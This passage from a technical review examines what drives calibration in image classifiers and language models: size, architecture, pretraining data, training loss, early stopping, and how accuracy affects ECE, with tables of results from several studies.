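The researchers also considered which model a user should choose when one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They assumed the user can reject low-confidence predictions at a fixed cost, as when a hospital sends a case to a doctor. The largest BiT cost the user less than the smallest as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of the predictions. Even ViT-B/32's 3-point advantage in ECE was usually worth less than ResNeXt-WSL's 3-point advantage in accuracy.

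### The amount and length of pretraining

BiT has versions pretrained on image collections of very different sizes, so Minderer and colleagues could test the effect of data without changing the architecture. After fine-tuning on ImageNet and temperature scaling, two sizes of BiT had these calibration errors:

| Pretraining collection | Images | ECE, BiT-R50x1 (26 million parameters) | ECE, BiT-R101x3 (388 million parameters) |
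|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85 | 2.72 |
| ImageNet-21K | 12.8 million | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 1.85 | 2.36 |

The largest collection has about 230 times as many images as the smallest, yet ECE hardly changed for the smaller model and showed no consistent trend for the larger one. Model size had a clearer effect, with ECE 0.5 to 1.3 points higher for the larger model, which is 15 times the size of the smaller one.

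These versions also differed in how long they had trained, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They pretrained BiT on different numbers of images for the same number of steps, and then on the same images for different numbers of steps. Each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule, so none was an intermediate checkpoint from a longer run. The number of images again had little consistent effect. Longer pretraining cut the larger BiT's classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9 to 2.8 points. This increase in ECE is about as large as the effect of size, and it agrees with the claim that long training harms calibration.

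The experiments varied only the amount of labelled data and the length of training, but the kind of pretraining may matter more. SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets, but SimCLR, which was pretrained without labels, had higher ECE at the same accuracy.

### Shifted images

Seventy-five of the 79 datasets contain ImageNet pictures with artificial damage, such as blur or compression, covering 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Other datasets contain drawings and sculptures of ImageNet objects, or photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

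ECE generally rose as image damage got worse, but it rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. In most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet pictures but better calibrated on badly damaged ones. The ranking of families was more stable. Models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were also unbeaten on both on the other natural datasets. For a network already trained on ImageNet, family is therefore a more reliable guide to calibration than size.

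EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a convolutional family, seemed to become better calibrated as images were more heavily corrupted. It was underconfident on uncorrupted images, and corruption tends to make models overconfident, so the two errors partly cancelled. It was the only family trained with label smoothing, which Minderer and colleagues think may explain the underconfidence. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with corruption, as it did in every other family. The apparent improvement therefore probably came from label smoothing rather than the architecture.

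### 523 ImageNet classifiers

In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) surveyed 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries. Across all of them, the correlation between ECE and the number of parameters was nearly zero. Within families the correlation was usually strong, but its direction varied. Larger models had worse ECE but better AUROC in DLA, a convolutional family, while the opposite was true in XCiT, a transformer family.

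The overall figure is near zero because opposite trends in different model families cancel out, so size can still affect calibration within a family. Parameter count helps predict calibration only if one also knows the family.

The best-calibrated classifiers were a subset of vision transformers, which also had the highest AUROC at every model size. The smallest of these, ViT-T/16, had an ECE of only 0.54 points. Other vision transformers with the same basic architecture but a different training recipe were unremarkable, even when trained on similar amounts of data, so a transformer architecture is not enough to produce good calibration.

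Galil and colleagues could not identify what the successful recipes had in common. Heavy image augmentation, or training on altered copies of images, was unlikely to be the reason. Large-scale pretraining was not necessary, because some vision transformers with no pretraining ranked their answers very well by confidence. Plex L, a large modified vision transformer whose developers pretrained it on 4 billion images to give good uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen vision transformers pretrained on the far smaller ImageNet-21K did better, including one with only 22 million parameters.

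The survey's most informative comparisons are between pairs of models that differ in a single training method. Distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, improved ECE and AUROC more than pretraining on ImageNet-21K or any other training method tested. It helped even when the teacher was much worse on both measures. The researchers do not know why, but architecture cannot be responsible because it is the same within each pair.

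The best-calibrated CLIP model had an ECE of 1.3 points, lower than 96% of the models, but it used an extra output layer trained on ImageNet. Adding such a layer made some other CLIP models less well calibrated.

### BERT and RoBERTa against networks without pretraining

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) compared the text models BERT and RoBERTa with two much smaller ones, DA and ESIM. The smaller models were not pretrained, but they started from pretrained word vectors.

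Each model learned three tasks. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, QQP whether two questions mean the same thing, and SWAG which of four sentences best continues a text. The researchers then tested each model both on new examples from the same dataset (in-domain) and on a different dataset for the same task (out-of-domain). The figures are ECE averaged over five fine-tuning runs:

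| Model | Parameters | SNLI | MNLI (out-of-domain) | QQP | TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.4 million | 1.0 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 40.4 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 1.3 | 12.8 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| BERT | 110 million | 2.5 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

From DA to ESIM, ECE rises with size on all three in-domain datasets, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted. BERT and RoBERTa are far larger than both, yet have lower ECE on QQP and SWAG. Their biggest advantages are on MNLI and HellaSWAG, two of the three out-of-domain datasets. However, DA and ESIM are better calibrated on SNLI, and ESIM is slightly better than both pretrained models on TwitterPPDB.

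Desai and Durrett credit pretraining, but their comparison of BERT with ESIM also changes size and architecture. BERT is a transformer about 28 times the size of ESIM, a recurrent network that reads text word by word. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa tests pretraining better, because both are transformers of similar size. RoBERTa's developers used more text, trained for longer and changed which words they masked during training. RoBERTa has the lower ECE on all three in-domain datasets, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. After temperature scaling, the advantage shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.3 points, so most of it came from the overall level of confidence.

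### Text encoders in several sizes

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, tested five sizes of BERT, from 4 million to 110 million parameters. The five models share the same training data and type of architecture, so the comparison isolates size well. Dan and Roth also tested ALBERT, which has the same number of layers and the same width as BERT-base but shares parameters across its layers, so it needs only 12 million.

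| Model | Layers, width | SNLI | SST-2 | QQP | SNLI to MNLI | QQP to TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2, 128 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| BERT-mini | 4, 256 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| BERT-small | 4, 512 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 9.0 |
| BERT-medium | 8, 512 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| BERT-base | 12, 768 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| ALBERT | 12, 768 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 |

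In-domain, ECE rises with size on SST-2, is lowest for the largest BERT on QQP, and shows no clear trend on SNLI. Out-of-domain, BERT-base has the lowest ECE of the five models on both tasks, and on MNLI its ECE is 12 points lower than BERT-tiny's. This is strong evidence that size is more than a minor factor, at least for small models on unfamiliar data.

Even where size affects calibration, parameter count can be a poor measure of size. BERT-mini has about 11 million parameters, nearly as many as ALBERT, but a higher ECE in every column. ALBERT has a lower ECE than BERT-base on five of the six in-domain tasks in the study, with about a ninth of the parameters.

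The two studies also suggest how much results vary between research groups. BERT-base has an ECE of 2.7 on QQP in Desai and Durrett's results and 1.5 in Dan and Roth's, although both are averages of five runs. That difference is larger than RoBERTa's in-domain advantage over BERT on any of the three tasks.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, compared base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They gave all the models the same kind of output layer, chose each learning rate from the same four values, and repeated the fine-tuning six times. The tasks used film reviews, MNLI and SWAG, each with an out-of-domain counterpart.

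The five families ranked fairly consistently across the three tasks. BERT had the highest in-domain ECE on all of them, and ELECTRA had the lowest or close to the lowest both in-domain and out-of-domain. XLNet's calibration worsened most when the data changed. Within the families, the large versions had slightly higher in-domain ECE than the base versions, except on SWAG, where they were clearly better calibrated. Out-of-domain, the large versions had lower ECE. Minderer and colleagues found the same reversal in image models, so it is one of the more dependable results about size.

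Xiao and colleagues suggest that BERT did worst because it learned from only 16 gigabytes of text, compared with 85 to 161 for the others. But the other families also used different pretraining tasks, so the comparison does not show that the amount of text was responsible. ELECTRA and RoBERTa are easier to compare because they are similar in size and learned from the same amount of text. RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words, while ELECTRA learned to detect words that another model had replaced. Xiao and colleagues think the detection task helped ELECTRA because its training text contained no artificial mask symbols and it learned from every word. They did not test this by changing only the pretraining task.

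### What "architecture" stands for

In most of these studies, the name of a family stands for a network design together with everything its developers did to train it. The comparisons hold different parts of this fixed:

| Comparison | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| ViT and BiT, Minderer and colleagues | Supervised pretraining, fine-tuning on ImageNet | Architecture, details of training |
| Versions of BiT, Minderer and colleagues | Architecture | Amount or length of pretraining |
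| Models with and without distillation, Galil and colleagues | Architecture, rest of the training | Distillation |
| BERT and RoBERTa, Desai and Durrett | Type of architecture, approximate size | Pretraining |
| Five text encoders, Xiao and colleagues | Fine-tuning method | Pretraining text and task, parts of the architecture |
| Five sizes of BERT, Dan and Roth | Pretraining data, type of architecture | Depth and width |

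The main evidence that architecture matters is the difference in calibration between ViT and BiT. Minderer and colleagues showed that model size and the amount of pretraining do not explain this difference, but other parts of the training recipe still could. They speculate that convolution's built-in assumptions about space harm calibration. Galil and colleagues later found differences among vision transformers, which make the training recipe a more plausible alternative explanation.

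Fine-tuning can affect calibration more than the choice of model family. Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa was fine-tuned on SNLI and had an ECE of 3.6 on MNLI, which it had not seen in training. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI, which gave higher accuracy on that dataset (86.4% against 78.8%) but an ECE of 10.3. This 6.7-point difference in ECE is larger than the average difference between RoBERTa and T5. Binning cannot explain it, since the second model's signed gap between confidence and accuracy was also 10.3 points.

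### Networks trained in the same way

Tao, Zhu and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using a public collection of convolutional networks built for comparing architectures. One part contains 6,466 networks that connect the same kinds of layer in different ways, each trained for 200 epochs. The other contains 32,768 versions of a single design with different layer widths, each trained for 90 epochs. Each network was trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

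Across the 6,466 designs, the ranking by ECE on CIFAR-10 did not correlate with the ranking on the reduced ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation was negative. Eleven vision transformers fine-tuned on the same three datasets gave a similar result.

In this controlled setting, the effect of width also depended on the dataset. Increasing model size by widening every layer from 8 to 64 filters made little difference on CIFAR-10 but raised ECE from about 3 to 8 points on the reduced ImageNet, the harder dataset.

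These results seem to contradict the stable ranking of families that Minderer and colleagues found, but that study took networks already trained on ImageNet and tested them on other pictures of the same classes, while Tao, Zhu and colleagues trained each network again for every dataset. The networks in the second study are also all variations on one small convolutional network, and they differ less than a transformer differs from a ResNet. The second study is closer to the situation of someone choosing a model to fine-tune on a new task, and it suggests that a low ECE on ImageNet is a poor guide. Text encoders may be more consistent, since the ranking that Xiao and colleagues found mostly held after separate fine-tuning on three tasks.

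### Mixture-of-experts and dense language models

Researchers can now also test the effect of architecture by comparing mixture-of-experts and dense language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

Tao, Dong and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, with the dense Qwen3-32B. The two are similar in total size, and the researchers say their training was closely matched. On MMLU-Pro, the mixture-of-experts model had lower ECE and higher AUROC, with and without its reasoning mode.

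This is only one pair of models, and the researchers say more are needed. They also inferred the models' confidence from hedging words, so the difference could come from how the two models phrase their answers. Distillation could also contribute to the difference if the developers used it for only one of the models, given how much it helped the image classifiers.

*Variational Routing* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of mixture-of-experts models. Granite, one of the three models it tested, had an ECE of 25.2 points on OpenBookQA before correction. The paper attributes such errors to the standard router, which always picks the highest-scoring experts and which it describes as prone to overconfidence. Comparing mixture-of-experts models with one another cannot show whether dense models would be better calibrated. Replacing Granite's router with a probabilistic one reduced the ECE to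 1.5 points, which is better evidence that routing affects calibration. This does not prove that routing caused the original error, because a correction can also reduce errors that have another cause, as histogram binning does.

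## The view that the training loss decides calibration

Size, architecture and pretraining data each predict calibration in some comparisons but not in others. A fourth view explains this by proposing that none of them affects calibration directly. On this view, a model of any size is calibrated when no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss on test data, and size and architecture matter only because they affect whether training reaches that point. The view combines a theorem about loss functions with a conjecture about training, and researchers disagree about the conjecture.

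### Proper losses

Most classifiers and pretrained-only language models minimise the negative log-likelihood, or log loss, in training. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper loss, meaning that it is lowest on average when the reported probability is the true one.

Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, its expected log loss is

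$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

Replacing every 70% with 60% lowers this to 0.673. The model can make that change without learning anything new about the questions. Even 50% would be slightly better than 70%, with a loss of 0.693.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turned this example into a general statement about yes-or-no predictions. A predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated exactly when

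$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every function } \kappa$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $\ell$ is the loss and $\kappa$ replaces each reported probability with another. (The loss must be strictly proper, so that only the true probability gives the minimum.) The proof is short. If $f$ is calibrated, the outcome occurs with probability $v$ whenever $f$ reports $v$, and no other number has a lower expected loss. If $f$ isn't calibrated, replacing each reported probability with the observed frequency lowers the loss.

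This condition is a form of local loss optimality. It is local because it compares a model only with adjusted versions of itself, so a very poor model can satisfy it. One example, from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, is a language model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use the same idea to split the loss into two parts:

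$$L(f) = \underbrace{L(f) - \min_g L(g \circ f)}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\min_g L(g \circ f)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Here $g$ is any adjustment of the model's outputs. The first part, the calibration error, is the loss that the best adjustment would remove. The second part, the refinement error, is the loss that remains, and it is smaller when the outputs separate the classes better. A larger model usually has a lower loss, but all of the improvement can be in the refinement error. A model can therefore get much better with size while its calibration stays the same.

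### Why minimising a proper loss is not always enough

A model trained on a proper loss can still be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues show this even for logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. In their example, cases of the first class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and cases of the second class between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. No S-curve can match these steps. The best-fitting one gives about 81% near the point 1, where the true probability jumps from 50% to 100%, so it is miscalibrated although it has the lowest loss that logistic regression can reach.

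A decision tree avoids this problem because it sorts cases into groups and assigns each group a probability. Changing those probabilities produces another decision tree, which training could have found. Training can find an adjusted model only if that model belongs to the family being searched.

Neural networks cannot represent every possible adjustment, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for smooth ones. For squared loss, they showed that

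$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

The gap is the largest reduction in loss that a smooth adjustment can achieve. The smooth calibration error, smCE, resembles ECE but uses smooth weights instead of bins. In the example of 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, smCE is 0.1 and the squared loss falls from 0.25 to 0.24, a gap of 0.01. The gap can be as small as the square of the calibration error, so an error of one point may add only 0.0001 to the loss. A model can therefore be very close to the lowest achievable loss and still have a calibration error of a few points.

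Błasiok and colleagues give three reasons why training a deep network would remove the gap, and only the first is a theorem. They prove that if training minimises squared loss plus a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of complexity, and a smooth adjustment adds at most one unit, the final gap is at most $\lambda$. The second reason, an informal one, is that a few extra layers could perform the adjustment, so developers of a leading model would already have captured the gain. The third, which they call speculative, is that ordinary gradient-based training finds such adjustments easily.

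On this account, extra depth should help calibration because a deeper network can represent more adjustments. On the capacity view, extra depth should harm calibration in networks trained on small datasets. Błasiok and colleagues reconcile the two by distinguishing training loss from test loss. Earlier image networks fitted small training sets completely, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. With massive training sets the two losses are nearly the same, so minimising one also minimises the other.

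### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by researchers at Apple, extends the argument to language models that write free-form answers. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Its training loss is defined over tokens, not over the answer these three texts share.

The researchers define a function $B$ that assigns every possible response to a group, usually a group of responses with the same meaning. For a question $x$, the model's probability for group $k$ is the total probability of the texts in it:

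$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's answer is the most probable group, $k^*$, and its confidence is $\pi_x(k^*)$. In practice one samples many responses and counts how many fall into the largest group. If 35 of 50 responses mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated with respect to $B$ if

$$P\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

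where $y$ is the reference answer. This is the usual definition of calibration, applied to groups of texts instead of classes.

The matching adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every text in the top group by one factor, which may depend only on the confidence:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\cdot e^{\tau(c)} \ \text{ if } z \text{ is in the top group, and } \propto p(z \mid x) \text{ otherwise}$$

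The function $\tau$ takes values between −1 and 1. To move a confidence of 70% to 60%, the adjustment multiplies the top group's texts by 0.643 ($\tau = -0.44$) and rescales everything to sum to one. The equivalence theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to $B$ if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected log loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log \tilde p(y \mid x)] \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

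The theorem holds for any way of grouping texts, including groupings that have nothing to do with meaning, so it can't explain why models should be calibrated for some groupings and not others. The explanation has to come from which adjustments a model can learn.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to carry out the adjustment through its next-token probabilities. The Apple researchers prove that the adjusted probability of each token is proportional to the original one times

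$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

where $g$ is the chance that the response will end up in the top group if this token comes next. In the Paris example, a first token that commits the model to Paris has $g = 1$ and a factor of 0.643. A token that commits it to Rome has $g = 0$ and a factor of 1. An opening such as "The", which leaves the chance of Paris at 70%, has a factor of 0.75, and its probability is unchanged after rescaling.

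To make the adjustment, the model must be able to estimate its own answer before writing anything, but it doesn't need to identify the correct one. Such an estimate is plausible when the question is the capital of France, and much less so when the problem takes ten steps of arithmetic.

The whole argument has three steps:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| If the model can predict its own distribution of answers, the adjustments are easy to learn | The researchers prove that a small addition to the model can represent them, but not that training finds it |
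| If an adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining has already made use of it | Conjecture, with a proof of a weaker statement |
| If no adjustment lowers the test loss, the model is calibrated | Proved, in both directions |

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) makes the weaker statement. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments to a model's predictions, and the model has the lowest loss among slightly larger networks, then none of those adjustments would lower the loss much further. Real training only approximates that minimum.

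The second step is the weakest because the gains can be very small. Correcting a probability from 70% to an accurate 60% lowers the log loss of an entire answer by 0.023, however many tokens it has. Over an answer of twenty tokens, that is about 0.001 per token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that recalibrating single-token predictions lowered the log loss by less than 0.34% in every case, which supports the conjecture for single tokens. But if a model's loss is around 2 per token, 0.34% is 0.007, several times the gain from correcting a ten-point error in the answers. Their result therefore doesn't show whether models are calibrated at the level of meaning.

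Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make a similar argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compare the total probability a model gives to all texts above a probability threshold with how often those texts occur. If the two differed much, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so they expect the difference to be small after pretraining. This is a weaker condition than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold. They use it to show that a well-trained model will still produce false statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

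Calibration errors in long generated texts are not easy to correct. By the same mathematics, the excess entropy that Cao and colleagues measured means that some adjustment of whole texts would lower the log loss. They proved that one could reduce the entropy without raising the log loss, given a tool that predicts the entropy of the remaining text. Predicting this is far harder than predicting whether the answer will be Paris, which may be why pretraining doesn't correct the error.

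### Experiments on pretrained-only models

The Apple researchers tested 28 pretrained-only models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level ones, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions.

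Every prompt contained five solved examples and asked for either a word or phrase, or a full sentence. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For the mathematics problems answered in a phrase, a program extracted and compared the final answers. For all other responses, a separate language model reduced each one to a short answer, and for factual questions it also judged which answers meant the same thing. The researchers measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a version of ECE without hard bin edges.

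Nearly all the models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four datasets. Whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence made little difference to calibration, although a sentence allows far more ways to word the same answer. Calibration was poor when the models reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems, which the theory allows.

The researchers also plotted calibration error against accuracy for every model and found no correlation. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish how they trained their models. This makes the result broader than a comparison of parameter counts but less controlled, since the models differ in training data as well as size. A weak trend within a single model family could be invisible in a plot of all the models.

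Another experiment tested the condition directly. The researchers trained a small LoRA adapter on each of five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each adapter learned to predict the distribution of the original model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. It was trained on the original model's 50 sampled answers, so the training did not require the correct answers. The score was the adapter's log loss on 2,000 held-out questions minus the entropy of the original model's answers, which is the lowest loss possible.

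The original model was well calibrated when the adapter came close to that minimum and poorly calibrated when it didn't. This is good evidence for the condition because the adapter never receives information about whether the model is right. However, the poor results among the fifteen all come from the five models reasoning step by step and the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences, so the correlation depends heavily on a single change in the prompt. The 0.5-billion-parameter model also qualifies the finding about size, because a very small model can be miscalibrated if it is too weak to predict its own answers.

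### How 50 samples affect the result

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of confidence in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* and found a bias in the usual way of measuring it. If one picks the most frequent answer and reports its frequency in the same samples, the confidence is too high on average, because an answer that happens to be overrepresented in those samples is more likely to be picked.

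Suppose a model gives each of two answers with 50% probability. In 50 samples, one answer will usually lead by chance, and the leader's share will average about 56%. This upward bias almost disappears when one answer is clearly more likely than the other. Wang, Xiao and colleagues avoid it by picking the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its frequency in the other half. Their estimate is slightly too low, because the answer picked from the first half is sometimes not the model's most likely one.

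They compared both estimates on five commercial assistants and three datasets. The held-out estimate gave an ECE 0.6 to 2.0 points lower in all fifteen combinations. The Apple study used the frequency in the same samples, so its models may be slightly less overconfident than they appear. The correction is too small to overturn the study's main finding, but it could matter for a subtle effect of model size, because weaker models probably have more near-ties, where the bias is largest.

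The assistants were far from calibrated. On SimpleQA, one of the datasets in the Apple study, their held-out ECE ranged from 17 to 51 points. Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning is therefore not enough to produce calibrated confidence, because the model's training also matters.

### Where training stops

Image classifiers trained with log loss are often overconfident, which seems to conflict with the view that log loss produces calibration. The Apple researchers think these classifiers differ from language models in when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, so most published language models are near their lowest test loss. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate, which can keep falling while test loss rises, as it did in Guo and colleagues' ResNet. Many published classifiers are therefore well past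 their lowest test loss.

Early stopping may matter less for language models than this suggests. Many of them see most of their training text only once, as Błasiok and colleagues point out, so each new batch also serves as test data.

Much of the evidence for the capacity view also fits the training-loss view. Under both, a network should become overconfident once it has fitted its training set. They differ about a large network with plenty of new data. Under the training-loss view, the network's capacity is no reason to expect overconfidence if training and test loss fall together. The capacity view implies using a smaller model to reduce overconfidence, whereas the training-loss view implies using an earlier checkpoint.

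An earlier checkpoint is only a partial solution, however. Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error separately while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the two reached their minimum at different times. When total loss is lowest, one error is falling as fast as the other is rising, so neither is at its minimum. The network still has some calibration error, and a simple adjustment would lower its loss further. The checkpoint with the lowest loss in a training run therefore need not be locally loss-optimal.

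Berta and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, and then applying that scaling. Across several architectures and kinds of data, this gave a lower test loss than choosing by the uncorrected loss. Under the stopping-point explanation, the choice of when to stop determines both how well the model distinguishes the classes and how well it is calibrated, but here temperature scaling handles calibration separately.

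### What this implies for fine-tuned T5 and RoBERTa

None of these studies tested the explanation on fine-tuned T5 or RoBERTa, so the following is an inference. Fine-tuning resembles training an image classifier more than it resembles pretraining, because it passes repeatedly over a limited set of labelled examples and people often judge the result by accuracy. A fine-tuned model's calibration therefore probably depends more on how far training went past the lowest test loss than on how well calibrated the model was during pretraining.

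The figures in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* make it possible to estimate how far each model was from local optimality. If a group of predictions has accuracy $a$ and confidence $c$, setting the confidence to $a$ lowers the log loss by

$$a\ln\frac{a}{c} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

For an accuracy of 60% and a confidence of 70%, this gives the earlier figure of 0.023. Applying the formula to a model's overall accuracy and average confidence gives a minimum, because dividing the predictions into groups cannot lower the total.

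| Dataset | T5-base | T5-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fine Foods | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.069 |
| DynaSent | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.181 | 0.155 |
| MNLI | 0.031 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.166 | 0.176 |

All sixteen models could have had a lower test loss without changing any of their answers. The possible reduction roughly doubles from T5-base to T5-large on all four datasets. For RoBERTa, it shrinks with size on three datasets and grows slightly on Yahoo Answers.

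If the stopping-point explanation is right, T5-large was trained further past its lowest test loss than T5-base, perhaps because a larger model fits the same examples in fewer steps. RoBERTa would have been trained further still at both sizes. In Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, which is consistent with this explanation. But the table can't show that the explanation is right, because by the theorem any miscalibrated model has some avoidable loss, whatever caused the miscalibration.

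A direct test would be to fine-tune both sizes of each model, save each one at its lowest validation loss and compare their calibration there. If T5-large and T5-base then had similar calibration errors, the original difference between them would be due to when training stopped. If the difference remained, size or something correlated with it would also affect calibration.

### Unfamiliar data and other kinds of confidence

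The theorem applies to one distribution of questions at a time. Low loss on web text as a whole doesn't guarantee low loss on trivia, where errors in one direction could offset opposite errors elsewhere. The Apple researchers assume that pretraining data is broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. They add that the model must be able to distinguish the kinds of question so that it can adjust its confidence separately for each.

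Proponents of this view would expect pretrained models to be poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA. Human writing repeats the misconceptions behind its questions, so a model that predicts such writing well should give those misconceptions high probability. Yet Kadavath and colleagues' largest pretrained-only models were close to calibrated on TruthfulQA when they answered with a letter. This result doesn't strictly contradict the theory, which permits miscalibration on unfamiliar data but doesn't require it. The theory is therefore hard to refute on such data.

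The theory also doesn't explain why larger text encoders and image classifiers tend to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data, because it is based on loss over familiar data, although a larger model may treat more data as familiar.

The finding that size makes no difference applies only to the frequency of sampled answers, in pretrained-only models that answer without step-by-step reasoning. The Apple researchers leave open whether stated confidence becomes calibrated in training. The argument about loss should also apply to lettered answers, since a letter is a single token, but calibration on those did improve with size. One possible reason for the difference is that small models handle the multiple-choice format poorly, but the theory doesn't predict how large a model must be to handle it well.

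## Whether the trend with size is more than rising accuracy

Much of the evidence that larger language models are better calibrated is that they have lower expected calibration error (ECE) than smaller ones. But larger models also answer more questions correctly, and higher accuracy can lower ECE even when a model's confidence is no better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. Researchers need to know how much of the drop in ECE comes from accuracy alone before they can credit size with better calibration.

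### A fixed confidence and a rising accuracy

Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence. All its predictions fall into one bin, so its ECE is the difference between 90% and its accuracy. At 45% accuracy, the ECE is 45 points. A larger version with the same 90% confidence and 75% accuracy has an ECE of 15 points. Both versions have an AUROC of 0.5 because their right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

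Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, write this in general form. With a constant confidence $q$ and an accuracy $a$,

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|$$

If the model is always fully confident, $q = 1$ and the ECE is $1 - a$, which is the error rate. The ECE of any model that is overconfident in every bin equals its signed gap, which can't exceed the error rate. The highest possible ECE for such a model is therefore 60 points if it is wrong on 60% of questions and 10 points if it is wrong on 10%. Dividing ECE by the error rate does not remove the effect of accuracy, because for the model that always reports 90%, the ratio still falls from 82% to 60% as accuracy rises.

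Real models vary their confidence, but the same thing can happen. Suppose two models, A and B, both have an average confidence of $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones, and both are overconfident in every bin. Yang and colleagues show that

$$\text{ECE}_A - \text{ECE}_B = (a_B - a_A)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

If a model's confidence stays at an average of 95% on right answers and 85% on wrong ones, each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.9 points. Raising accuracy from 45% to 75% therefore lowers ECE from 44.5 to 17.5 points. AUROC stays the same if the distributions of confidence on right answers and on wrong answers don't change.

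The lower ECE still helps users. Someone who takes a reported 90% literally is misled less by a model that is right 75% of the time than by one that is right 45%. But the improvement comes from more accurate answers rather than better confidence estimates, so it would disappear on harder questions where the larger model's accuracy fell to 45%.

### Eleven small models that state their confidence

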